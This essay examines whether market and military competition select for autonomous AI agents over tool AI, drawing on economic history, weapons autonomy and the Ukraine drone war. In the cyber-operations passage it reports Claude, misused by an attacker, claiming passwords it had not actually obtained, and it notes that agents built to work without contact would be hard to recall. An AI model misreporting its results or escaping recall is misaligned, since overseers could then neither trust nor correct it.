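Alternatively, markets may select strongly, but for something other than productivity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice. They had data on physical quantities as well as revenue, so they could separate efficient production from high prices. They found that a plant's survival depended on its profitability, which depended heavily on demand for its output. For example, an inefficient concrete plant may do well if it is the only one near a building boom.

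An AI product could likewise gain market share for reasons unrelated to how well it does its job, such as being preinstalled on a popular phone, as in the earlier example.

Cars provide a much longer record. In 1903, 57 car companies started up and 27 went bankrupt, according to American Heritage's *Man Who Saved Cadillac*. Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, studied the industry with methods biologists use on fossils, treating each model as a species that appears in one year and vanishes in another. Their data covered 3,575 models from 1896 onwards, according to ASME's *Does Competition Drive Innovation?* As their title indicates, they explain the changing variety of models by competition and extinction.

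This is compatible with what Dosi and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. Bankruptcy ends a firm, but a car model usually ends because its maker withdraws it, often to replace it with a redesigned one, and the maker may not lose any customers. Competition among models can therefore be intense while their makers keep their market shares for decades.

### When early luck decides

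In the replicator equation, a better design always wins in the end. That may not be true if a design becomes more attractive as more people use it.

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of what economists call lock-in, where people keep using an established technology even when a better one is available. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists had learned on them, and typists learned on them because offices had them. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a different layout. David reported in 1985 that, according to US Navy experiments, its extra speed would pay for retraining typists within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

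W. Brian Arthur showed mathematically how a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who buys later. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all follow their own tastes, and the lead goes back and forth. But once B is more than 20 users ahead, even buyers whose own tastes favor A choose B, and B takes every later sale. A chance run of early customers can therefore decide the market permanently. If A would have improved more with use, the market ends up with the worse technology.

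Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the keyboard story was largely wrong. They found the Navy's experiments badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer who stood to profit from the patent, was involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no reason to retrain typists on Dvorak's layout. They also argued more generally that if a much better standard exists, somebody can make money by getting people to switch, perhaps by paying for their training, so serious and lasting mistakes should be rare.

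Their evidence weakens David's example more than Arthur's model. Whether somebody can profit from switching depends on whether anyone owns the better standard and how many people have to switch at once. Lock-in seems most likely where switching is expensive and the benefits are too spread out for one company to collect.

Switching between AI models is often easy, because a business can replace one with another by changing a few lines of code. Replacing an agent with an adviser would be harder if the business had already dismissed the clerks who used to make the decisions. Early enthusiasm could then keep agents in place even where advisers would have served better. The same mechanism can also protect tool AI. A hospital that has built its procedures around a doctor's signature might keep using advisers long after agents had become reliable.

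### Competition and safety

Markets reward qualities that buyers notice and will pay for, which sometimes include safety. Hendrycks acknowledges that AI developers have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He cites the field's history as evidence. Programmers once wrote an AI system's rules by hand. Later they chose which features of the data a system should consider, then let it find the features itself, and eventually let it learn without labelled examples. People had less oversight at each step, and researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI now talk about "steering" it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it explain how to build a bomb.

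Boudry and Friederich answer that two other dangerous technologies, air travel and nuclear power, grew safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely. They investigate accidents thoroughly, and a serious failure can badly damage their business. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed lapses in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, even including accidents and waste, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core will suffer damage have also fallen over the decades.

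Hendrycks's history describes a loss of transparency, while the aviation and nuclear figures measure deaths and expected failures. An opaque system can have fewer accidents than a transparent one, so AI could have become both harder to understand and safer to use. To decide whether competition has made AI less safe, we would need rates of harm for similar uses over many years.

Regulation also helped make both industries safer. Boudry and Friederich say that competition need not erode safety "provided that" buyers, regulators and liability laws encourage it. Hendrycks himself credits a strict regulator with the fall in American aviation deaths. In nuclear power, regulation probably did more than customers, because households can't tell which reactor their electricity came from. American law has even capped the industry's liability for accidents since 1957. The two cases show that firms can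 compete under strict rules, but they are little evidence of what the same firms would have done without them.

Boudry and Friederich concede two important differences between these technologies and AI. One is that AI has a wider range of uses. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for uranium enrichment. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands or seize computing resources, and it may pose dangers nobody has thought of yet. But they argue that a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests and rules. The variety of uses may make AI hard to regulate, they say, but it gives no reason to expect selfish systems to do better.

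The other difference is that engineers understand how a reactor works, but developers often can't explain or predict what a neural network does. Boudry and Friederich compare this to plant breeding before genetics. Breeders didn't know how inheritance worked and occasionally produced a poisonous variety of potato, but they could still choose which plants to grow. They found out a potato was poisonous when somebody ate it, whereas a fault in an AI system that appears only in rare circumstances, or only when nobody is checking, might pass through many rounds of selection.

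Market pressure for safety is strongest where the buyer bears the harm and can trace it to the product. The passengers on an unsafe aeroplane are the airline's own customers, and a crash is impossible to hide. But if an AI agent cheats a supplier or helps a fraudster, its owner may be satisfied with it. Market pressure should therefore do more to make AI agents reliable than to protect outsiders, unless liability law makes the owner pay.

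### Technologies that stalled

Some technologies have failed to spread despite offering their users an obvious advantage. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, could fly from London to New York in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France operated it regularly, with fourteen aircraft between them. Other airlines had taken options on dozens more but dropped them.

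Part of the explanation is ordinary market selection. Concorde burned a lot of fuel for each of its hundred or so passengers, and oil became much more expensive just before it entered service. But governments also restricted the market. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American rival, and in 1973 the American aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic booms. The ban ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles and lasted until June 2025, when the president ordered the regulator to repeal it.

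The ban shows that a government can hold back a faster product for decades, at least when a few large companies make it and everyone can hear it being used. We can't know how many supersonic airliners there would be without the ban.

Genetically modified crops are a more mixed case. American farmers plant them on more than 90% of their maize, soya and cotton land. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Yet they feed their animals large quantities of imported modified soya. European restrictions on growing the crops have held for a generation, but farmers there meet their demand by buying from places without those restrictions.

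Nuclear power is another example. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think that safety rules became so strict that they badly hampered its growth. If those analysts are right, the rules made nuclear power safer and less common, which reduced its benefits for climate and air quality.

These examples count against a version of the selection argument in which any useful technology spreads whatever people do. They give less reason to think that people could stop AI agents from spreading. An agent makes no noise, a company can use it without telling anyone, and an agent on a server abroad can do the same work as one at home. A ban on agents in one country might therefore resemble Europe's policy on genetically modified crops more than America's ban on sonic booms.

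### The market for AI

A handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a single chief executive's decision can change a large part of the supply. Among so few competitors, luck and personality may easily count for more than any general tendency. Far more businesses use the models, and each decides how much to delegate. If the market selects AI systems by how autonomous they are, it probably does so mainly among the businesses that use them.

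Developers also copy one another quickly. In December 2024 Google released Deep Research, an agent that spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI released a product with the same name and purpose about two months later, and the search company Perplexity did so within another two weeks. Neither had to lose its business before adopting the idea. Hendrycks describes the same behaviour in social media, where TikTok's rivals responded to its success by offering their own short videos.

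Alchian's test of survival, realised profit, hardly applies yet to companies that spend far more than they earn. In September 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Such a company survives as long as investors believe in its future, so for now investors do much of the selecting.

Blume and Easley show that, in theory and under certain conditions, bad investors lose their money to good ones, and the firms that bad investors support disappear. One condition is that investors can trade claims on every possible outcome, which real markets don't allow. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, optimists push up the price of an asset until better-informed investors prefer to spend their money instead of saving it. That choice is sensible, but it shrinks the better-informed investors' share of the wealth, and the optimists remain. So investors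 could keep funding AI agents for some time after the evidence had turned against them.

Market shares in AI can nonetheless move much faster than in manufacturing. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had increased its share of business use from 12% to 32% since 2023, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 25%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers. If they are roughly right, the ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's rose more than fivefold in about eighteen months. In the replicator equation, that corresponds to a yearly advantage of about 110%, compared with 10% in the worked example. At that rate, a design could go from a tenth of the market to half of it in two years.

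The figures don't show which qualities customers were choosing. Both companies sold chatbots and agents throughout, and a difference in price or programming ability could have caused the shift. But the figures do suggest that buyers of AI may respond much faster than Dosi and colleagues' results for factories imply.

### Failing, and expecting to fail

Competition can change an industry in two ways, which Alchian called adoption and adaptation. In adoption, firms that happen to suit the environment survive and the rest go out of business. In adaptation, firms change what they do, by imitation or by trial and error. Selection arguments often describe adoption, in which cautious companies go out of business. Most of the evidence about AI so far concerns adaptation, in which companies change course because they expect to lose otherwise.

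Firms adapt according to managers' forecasts, which may be wrong, whereas bankruptcy depends on what customers and lenders actually do. But adaptation can be much faster than bankruptcy, because every developer can change its plans in the same month.

When a firm fails, all its practices, good and bad, tend to disappear, and the surviving firms' habits become more common, including those nobody has noticed. By contrast, a firm that adapts usually changes only what it believes is holding it back.

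For example, in 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied whatever its rivals did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that critics have since held this decision against the company.

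This is good evidence that a voluntary promise may not last in a competitive industry. Anthropic kept its place in the market and changed the promise, so this isn't an example of a reckless firm driving out a cautious one. Competition is the obvious explanation, since a pause hurts a company most when its rivals carry on. But a company might also revise such a policy because it decided the original conditions were badly drawn, and we can't tell from the decision alone how much each reason counted.

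How much market share a developer would lose by pausing depends on the strength of selection. If a developer with 30% of the market stopped releasing new models for a year, and customers moved to its rivals as fast as Menlo's figures suggest they can, its share would drop to about 12%. If they moved at a tenth of that speed, it would still have about 28%. Managers who fear the first outcome may abandon a pause that would have led to the second, and they can't find out which outcome to expect without pausing. A rule that made all the leading developers pause together would remove most of the risk in either case.

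## How strongly military rivalry selects among weapons

A company whose rivals have better products usually loses customers slowly and has time to respond, but an army whose rivals have better weapons may lose the war before it can catch up. Selection arguments about AI depend heavily on this difference, because it suggests that governments can't risk having a mediocre army even though markets may tolerate mediocre products for decades.

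### Defeat, imitation and fear

Suppose a state equips its army with effective drones that find their own targets. A hostile neighbour without such drones may lose a war and cease to exist, and its methods will disappear with it. Or the neighbour's generals may buy drones after seeing them succeed in a war elsewhere, or even before any war, because they suspect what the other side is building. If states are the units in the Price equation, the neighbour's elimination contributes to the selection term, while imitation and fear contribute to the transmission term because they change what surviving states do.

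Defeat used to be common. Fazal notes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. But much of this had little to do with the quality of armies. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, and a state's power was only loosely related to its survival.

Conquest has eliminated almost no states since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States has upheld, and warns that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences change. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a newer book by Lemke has similar findings and also covers groups that held territory but lacked international recognition. Defeat made death more likely, but the post-1945 norm of sovereignty seems to have lowered death rates, more for these groups than for recognised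 states.

A state that loses a war today is more likely to lose territory than to cease to exist. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia survived and has since bought new weapons from India and France.

States need only a convincing example to imitate one another. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that rival states copy the military innovations of the most capable among them, until their weapons and even their strategies look alike. Horowitz (2018) gives the example of Prussia in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. By the middle of the nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army first worked out how to combine them to project power quickly, and other armies then reorganised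 to do the same. But Horowitz also cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army after independence, which shows that militaries often imitate the form of more powerful ones against their own interests.

Fear can lead states to adopt a technology without an example to follow. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology because they want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

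A simple calculation shows when fear is enough. Suppose a government thinks its rival will build a weapon with probability p. Lacking the weapon when the rival has it would cost the government L, and having it when the rival lacks it would bring a gain of G. If both have it, neither gains an advantage. The weapon itself costs C, which includes the risk of accidents and loss of control as well as money. The government does better by building it if:

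pL + (1 − p)G > C

For a purely defensive government, G is zero, so it builds the weapon whenever p is greater than C ÷ L. If C is 10 and L is 50, it builds if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 20%. Two such governments can both build a weapon that neither wanted. But if L is smaller than C, a defensive government won't build the weapon even if it is certain that its rival will. L measures the harm from lacking this particular weapon, so it is small if other weapons would meet the threat equally well.

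### Competition as the force behind technology

Scholars have long disagreed about whether societies choose their technologies. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology as a force that carries people along. Later sociologists, the constructivists, studied how inventions such as the bicycle came about and found people with competing visions making decisions. They saw nothing that fixed the bicycle's design in advance.

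In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a way to reconcile the two views. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies. This is his answer to a well-known objection to determinism, that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. He restated the proposal in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

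In Dafoe's account, a society can ignore a new technology as long as its competitors do. Once a competitor gains wealth or military strength from it, the others must adopt it or risk losing resources to the adopter. People may make local decisions for many reasons, but economic competition limits which of the resulting ways of life can last, and military competition limits them further. In his thesis, Dafoe added the natural environment as another constraint, since a society can do well against its rivals and still exhaust the resources it lives on.

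The theory applies only under certain conditions, and the most important is scale. Dafoe argues that broad trends in history can have different causes from small details, just as the moon causes the tide while wind causes ripples. Competition explains why aircraft in general get faster, even if constructivists are right about why a particular aircraft has the wing it has. The competition also has to reach the society in question, and the technology has to give an advantage large enough to matter.

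Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gun-making under central control in the seventeenth century. Gun design changed little for some two centuries afterward. Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan forgot how to make firearms, since farmers went on using matchlocks to scare animals away from their crops. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could from the West.

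The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea had made this long refusal possible. A country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to refuse. Japan's case therefore supports Dafoe's claim that competition eventually overrides such choices, but it also shows that this can take two hundred years. People who want time to make AI safe would welcome a delay of even twenty years.

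His example of Britain's national grid is weaker. He says Britain relied on local power stations until the Second World War made this too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. But Parliament had authorised the grid in 1926, so ordinary economic pressure probably explains more of the change than war does.

Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, but he thinks it still influences governments because they anticipate it. This makes the theory harder to test, because if leaders are responding to a threat that exists only in their forecasts, a critic can attribute their behaviour to an ideology of military greatness, as Dafoe acknowledges. He also says that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people at critical moments, and he joined DeepMind partly to advise such people.

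### Ten thousand years of weapons

If competition matters more than local preferences, a society's weapons should depend more on its contacts than on its internal features. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) tested a similar prediction in *Rise of the war machines*. They chose 35 places, from Upper Egypt to Iceland, and recorded which of 46 military technologies the societies there, 373 in all, used at each century mark up to the Industrial Revolution. They then combined the technologies into one score and looked for what best predicted a place's score a hundred years later.

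A place's existing score was by far the best predictor. The other predictors were the arrival of iron and cavalry, world population, having a language related to those of well-armed societies, nearness to the Silk Routes and, less reliably, crop yields. Without past scores and cultural similarity, the model still explained 72% of the variation. A state's population, territory, administrative hierarchy and quality of government had no detectable effect. Arabian societies, for instance, were fairly small in the early first millennium, but they adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade drew them closer to the Persian and Roman empires.

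Societies also came to share the same packages of weapons, as Waltz would expect. But some of the change came from countering weapons rather than copying them. For example, armourers developed mail, scales and plate as bows and crossbows became more powerful.

These results fit Dafoe's theory but don't isolate the effect of competition. Places on the Silk Routes received news and trade as well as enemies, and Turchin and colleagues had no direct measure of how much fighting there was. They also couldn't distinguish places that adopted a weapon from places that a better-armed society conquered. World population is the same for every place at a given date, so it may stand in for anything else that rose over the centuries. The data are also recorded at hundred-year intervals, so they could miss a society that refused a weapon for eighty years, and they can't show whether governments could hold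 back a kind of AI for twenty.

### What adoption costs

Even when a weapon has proved itself, many states don't copy it. Horowitz explains this with what he calls adoption-capacity theory: the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, his 2010 book, covers cases that differ in both respects:

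| Innovation | Money required | Organisational change required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers as mobile airfields | High | High | Most states chose submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states built them, and many others relied on American protection |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

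The history of the aircraft carrier shows why organisation matters. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used the aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own. Even after everyone understood this, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

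Some features of AI favour its rapid spread among militaries, and others hinder it. Training an advanced system takes a lot of expensive hardware, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to copy. Commercial demand also tends to spread a technology quickly, as it did with railways, whereas stealth aircraft have no civilian market and have spread slowly. But an AI system that changed who commands and who gets promoted would meet resistance. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Maven didn't threaten anyone's status, but the X-47B could have threatened that of pilots, and the US military declined to fund it further. The navy later ordered an uncrewed aircraft to refuel piloted planes.

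Most of this theory comes from studies of single weapons. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have had more profound military effects than single weapons have, and that political scientists have mostly neglected them. If AI is like electricity, armies may adopt it everywhere without ever deciding to adopt AI agents.

### A trend that people kept going

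From the 1950s to the 1980s, the typical miss distance of American long-range nuclear missiles fell from a few kilometres to about a hundred metres. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that this was neither a natural trend nor an inevitable result of the Cold War.

Missiles used gyroscopes and accelerometers to steer, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked to make these instruments ever more precise. Draper needed customers who wanted that precision. The air force wanted it because it planned to hit Soviet missile silos. The navy at first cared much less, because it meant its Polaris missiles to threaten cities, and a missile can miss the centre of a city by a kilometre and still destroy it. The navy later sought the accuracy to attack silos too. Airlines bought similar instruments but wanted reliability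 and low cost, so civilian navigation developed differently.

MacKenzie compared the trend to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officers expected accuracy to improve, so they paid for the work that improved it, and anyone who stopped paying would have fallen behind the forecast. If enough of them had stopped expecting accuracy to improve, the improvement would have slowed.

This doesn't refute Dafoe, because the Soviet Union also made its missiles more accurate and each side watched the other. But the rivalry alone didn't determine which quality of their missiles they improved. A country that only wanted to deter an attack could have spent the money on hiding its missiles. Similarly, fear of a rival's AI may guarantee large budgets without determining whether armies spend them on agents, on tools for analysts or on defences against both.

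### Weapons that choose their targets

Militaries have long used self-guided weapons, and they have kept some and abandoned others. In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking ships. It could fly more than 400 kilometres, and its target would have moved by the time it arrived, so it searched the area and attacked a ship that matched its instructions. Its weakness was that the officers who fired it could seldom be sure which other ships would be there. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s without ever using it in battle. The end of the Cold War had also removed the Soviet fleet it was meant to sink, so we can't attribute its withdrawal to its autonomy alone.

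Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, did better. Several countries bought it, including China and India. Both weapons were given a lot of autonomy, but the Harpy's task was easier because an air-defence radar can be identified by its signal, whereas a warship on a crowded sea can look much like a freighter.

Close-range missile defence gives the strongest case for removing people from a decision. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. A sea-skimming missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the gun's effective range, roughly 1.5 kilometres, in five seconds. No crew could approve each shot in that time. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was not in automatic mode, and killed 37 sailors.

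Automation has also killed people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries that relied heavily on automatic identification shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The US Army kept the Patriot and changed how crews operated it. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, counted at least thirty countries with automatic defences of this general kind. Crews can supervise these defences and switch them off, and a gun that shoots at fast objects approaching a ship has few ways to fail besides shooting the wrong object.

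### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much harsher test, because both sides build drones in enormous numbers and change the designs within weeks. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, who steers using the drone's camera. Jammers break the link, often in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to the enemy's equipment. One solution is software that lets the pilot select a target on the screen, so that the drone can follow it and finish the attack without the link.

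Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without the guidance and 1.3 with it. If an ordinary drone costs $500, each hit without guidance costs about $3,300, so guidance would lower the cost per hit if it added less than $2,000 to the price of each drone.

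This is good evidence for the third premise of the selection argument, that competition rewards autonomy. All three mechanisms operate here, although the fighting eliminates designs and sometimes units, not states. Each army can see what works, copy it from wreckage and expect the other to do the same.

However, jamming favours any drone that doesn't need a radio link, and autonomy is only one way to build one. Russian and Ukrainian units also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, often for ten kilometres or more. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But it is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Jamming has therefore led to both more autonomous drones and fibre-guided drones that are no more autonomous than earlier ones. Which design prevails depends on the price of fibre, the quality of the software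 and the terrain, and armies may well keep both.

### Who sets the limits

American policy allows a good deal of autonomy in weapons. The defence department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some kinds, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

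In early 2026 the department pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied it with Claude, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might be critical for national defence but current models weren't reliable enough to control them. At the end of February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar principles. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a related one.

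The pressure in this case came from one very powerful customer that wanted to decide for itself how to use what it bought, though Hendrycks might take it as a plain case of competition punishing caution, since a rival was ready to take the contract. No enemy had defeated an American force with autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's statement suggests that the department would accept some limits from a supplier. The department could require stricter limits as easily as looser ones, which an ordinary market with thousands of buyers can't do.

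Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. Their expert group works by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. Under its latest mandate, the group was to finish its work by the end of 2026. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly backed further progress by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. The large majority is some evidence of a norm, but most of the countries in it were never likely to lead in these weapons.

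### What made restraint hold or leak

States have sometimes given up weapons they could build. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. Biological weapons act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops, so C in the calculation above was large. L was small, since the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons and lost little by having no biological weapons of its own.

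The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Some participants believed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected the violations and publicly accused the Soviet Union, but it still didn't resume making biological weapons, contrary to what a simple arms-race theory would predict.

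Governments have also mostly declined to hand nuclear launch decisions over to machines, even though a missile can arrive within half an hour. The United States, Britain and France have committed to keeping people in control, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, and missile submarines reduce the need for haste because they would survive a first strike and could answer it later.

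Here too the record isn't perfect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. Once activated by leaders, it would pass the power to launch to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. Its designers had considered and rejected a version with no people in it. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Horowitz also mentions reports that Russia was designing an autonomous submarine that could carry nuclear weapons.

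More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode without anyone's decision. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they were leaving it because they feared a Russian invasion. The greater threat had raised their estimate of L, though none of them had lost a war for lack of mines.

The conditions that helped restraint hold are mostly absent for drones that guide themselves. Self-guidance makes a drone much more useful, a single mistake seldom endangers the country using the drone, and an inspector would have trouble detecting the capability. Horowitz points out that an autonomous version of the Reaper, a large American drone that pilots fly remotely, would look the same from the outside because only its software would differ. Delegating nuclear launch to a machine adds little, and a single mistake could endanger the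 country that delegated it, so restraint there could last even if restraint over drones collapses.

### Narrow tasks and open-ended goals

Almost all of this evidence concerns autonomy in narrow tasks. A Phalanx shoots at things that approach its ship, and a Ukrainian drone follows the vehicle that its pilot selected. The drone is goal-directed in a small way, since it changes course when the vehicle turns, but it can't decide that destroying a fuel depot would serve the war better. No army has asked for a drone that can make that kind of decision. Commanders need to know what a weapon will do so that they can plan around it. Armies also train their officers, for much of their careers, to carry out other people's intentions.

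Military rivalry may strongly favour more autonomy at the moment of attack while doing little to favour open-ended goal pursuit. It gives even less direct support to self-serving drives. A missile that tried to preserve itself would be useless, and an army that discovered a drone avoiding dangerous missions would want to correct it, even though the army might reward some kinds of aggression.

The pressure is different for planning and command. Horowitz describes possible layers of algorithms that would coordinate many forces and help commanders revise battle plans during the fighting. Such a system could begin as tool AI, with officers approving each recommendation. If an enemy's system allowed its forces to react in seconds, those officers would have a reason to approve whole plans instead of single actions, and then to set only the objective. This would be a military version of the gradual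 delegation Hendrycks describes. It is plausible, but the experience of Phalanx doesn't establish it, because controlling a gun that has five seconds to act is much simpler than doing the work of a general staff.

Cyber operations come closest to an existing example. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, and people intervened at a few key decisions. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to keep changing its methods, so goal-directedness is far more useful there than in following a truck. The intruder may also have to operate without contact, since messages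 to its operators could give it away. An agent built to work under those conditions would be hard for its own side to call back, even if it did not try to resist.

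## Whether autonomy is the trait that competition rewards

The third premise of the selection argument is that competition rewards autonomy and goal-directedness. For autonomy, this means that people who stop checking an AI's work must do better than people who keep checking it. An intruder in a hostile network may have nobody to ask for instructions, but most people who use AI can check its work. For example, an accountant can read a letter before sending it, and a programmer can review a change before accepting it.

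Sales figures can't settle this, because a claim about fitness needs a measure that doesn't depend on which products win. A simple one compares the cost of approving each action with the harm that approval prevents. Suppose each approval costs c in wages and delay, the AI makes a mistake with probability e, the person approving catches a fraction k of the mistakes, and each mistake costs the user D. Dropping the approval pays if:

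c > e × k × D

Suppose it costs a shop $2 to have a clerk approve each refund an AI issues. The AI gets 2% of refunds wrong, the clerk would catch half of those mistakes, and an average mistake costs $100. Approval then costs $2 per refund and prevents an average of $1 in losses, so a sensible shop drops it. If the same AI were making loan decisions and an average mistake cost $10,000, approval would prevent an average of $100 in losses per loan, and the bank would keep it.

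Autonomy can therefore become worthwhile even if the AI doesn't improve, for example because delays become more expensive or because clerks get bored and catch fewer mistakes. D includes only the harm the user pays for.

### The case for agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as a safer design in the early 2010s. He pointed out that software often calculates which action would best serve some aim, then either shows that action to a person or carries it out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can build software that shows the best action without taking it, which would still be extremely useful. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no incentive to trick anyone into taking it.

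In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern replies that agents will beat tools on both speed and intelligence. Suppose AI does 90 minutes of a 100-minute job and a person spends the other ten approving the result. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 19 minutes, more than half of which is approval. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 10.9 minutes with approval and 0.9 without. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole job. Users therefore gain more from removing the person as AI improves, even if the person catches mistakes as well as before.

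People may not stay that good at checking a computer's choices. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. By then, the players approving the program's moves were introducing mistakes as well as catching them.

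*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes another possible advantage, separate from speed or skill, which is that people often bargain better through someone less desperate for a deal. A seller who approves every offer may give way at the last minute, but an agent with a fixed minimum price won't. Owners could set their agents' preferences quite freely, but if everyone made their agents tough bargainers, more deals would fail and everyone might be worse off.

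Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each experiment shows only whether a sample melts at one temperature. If someone else picks the temperatures at random, finding the answer to within a degree takes on the order of a thousand experiments. A program that picks its own can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten experiments.

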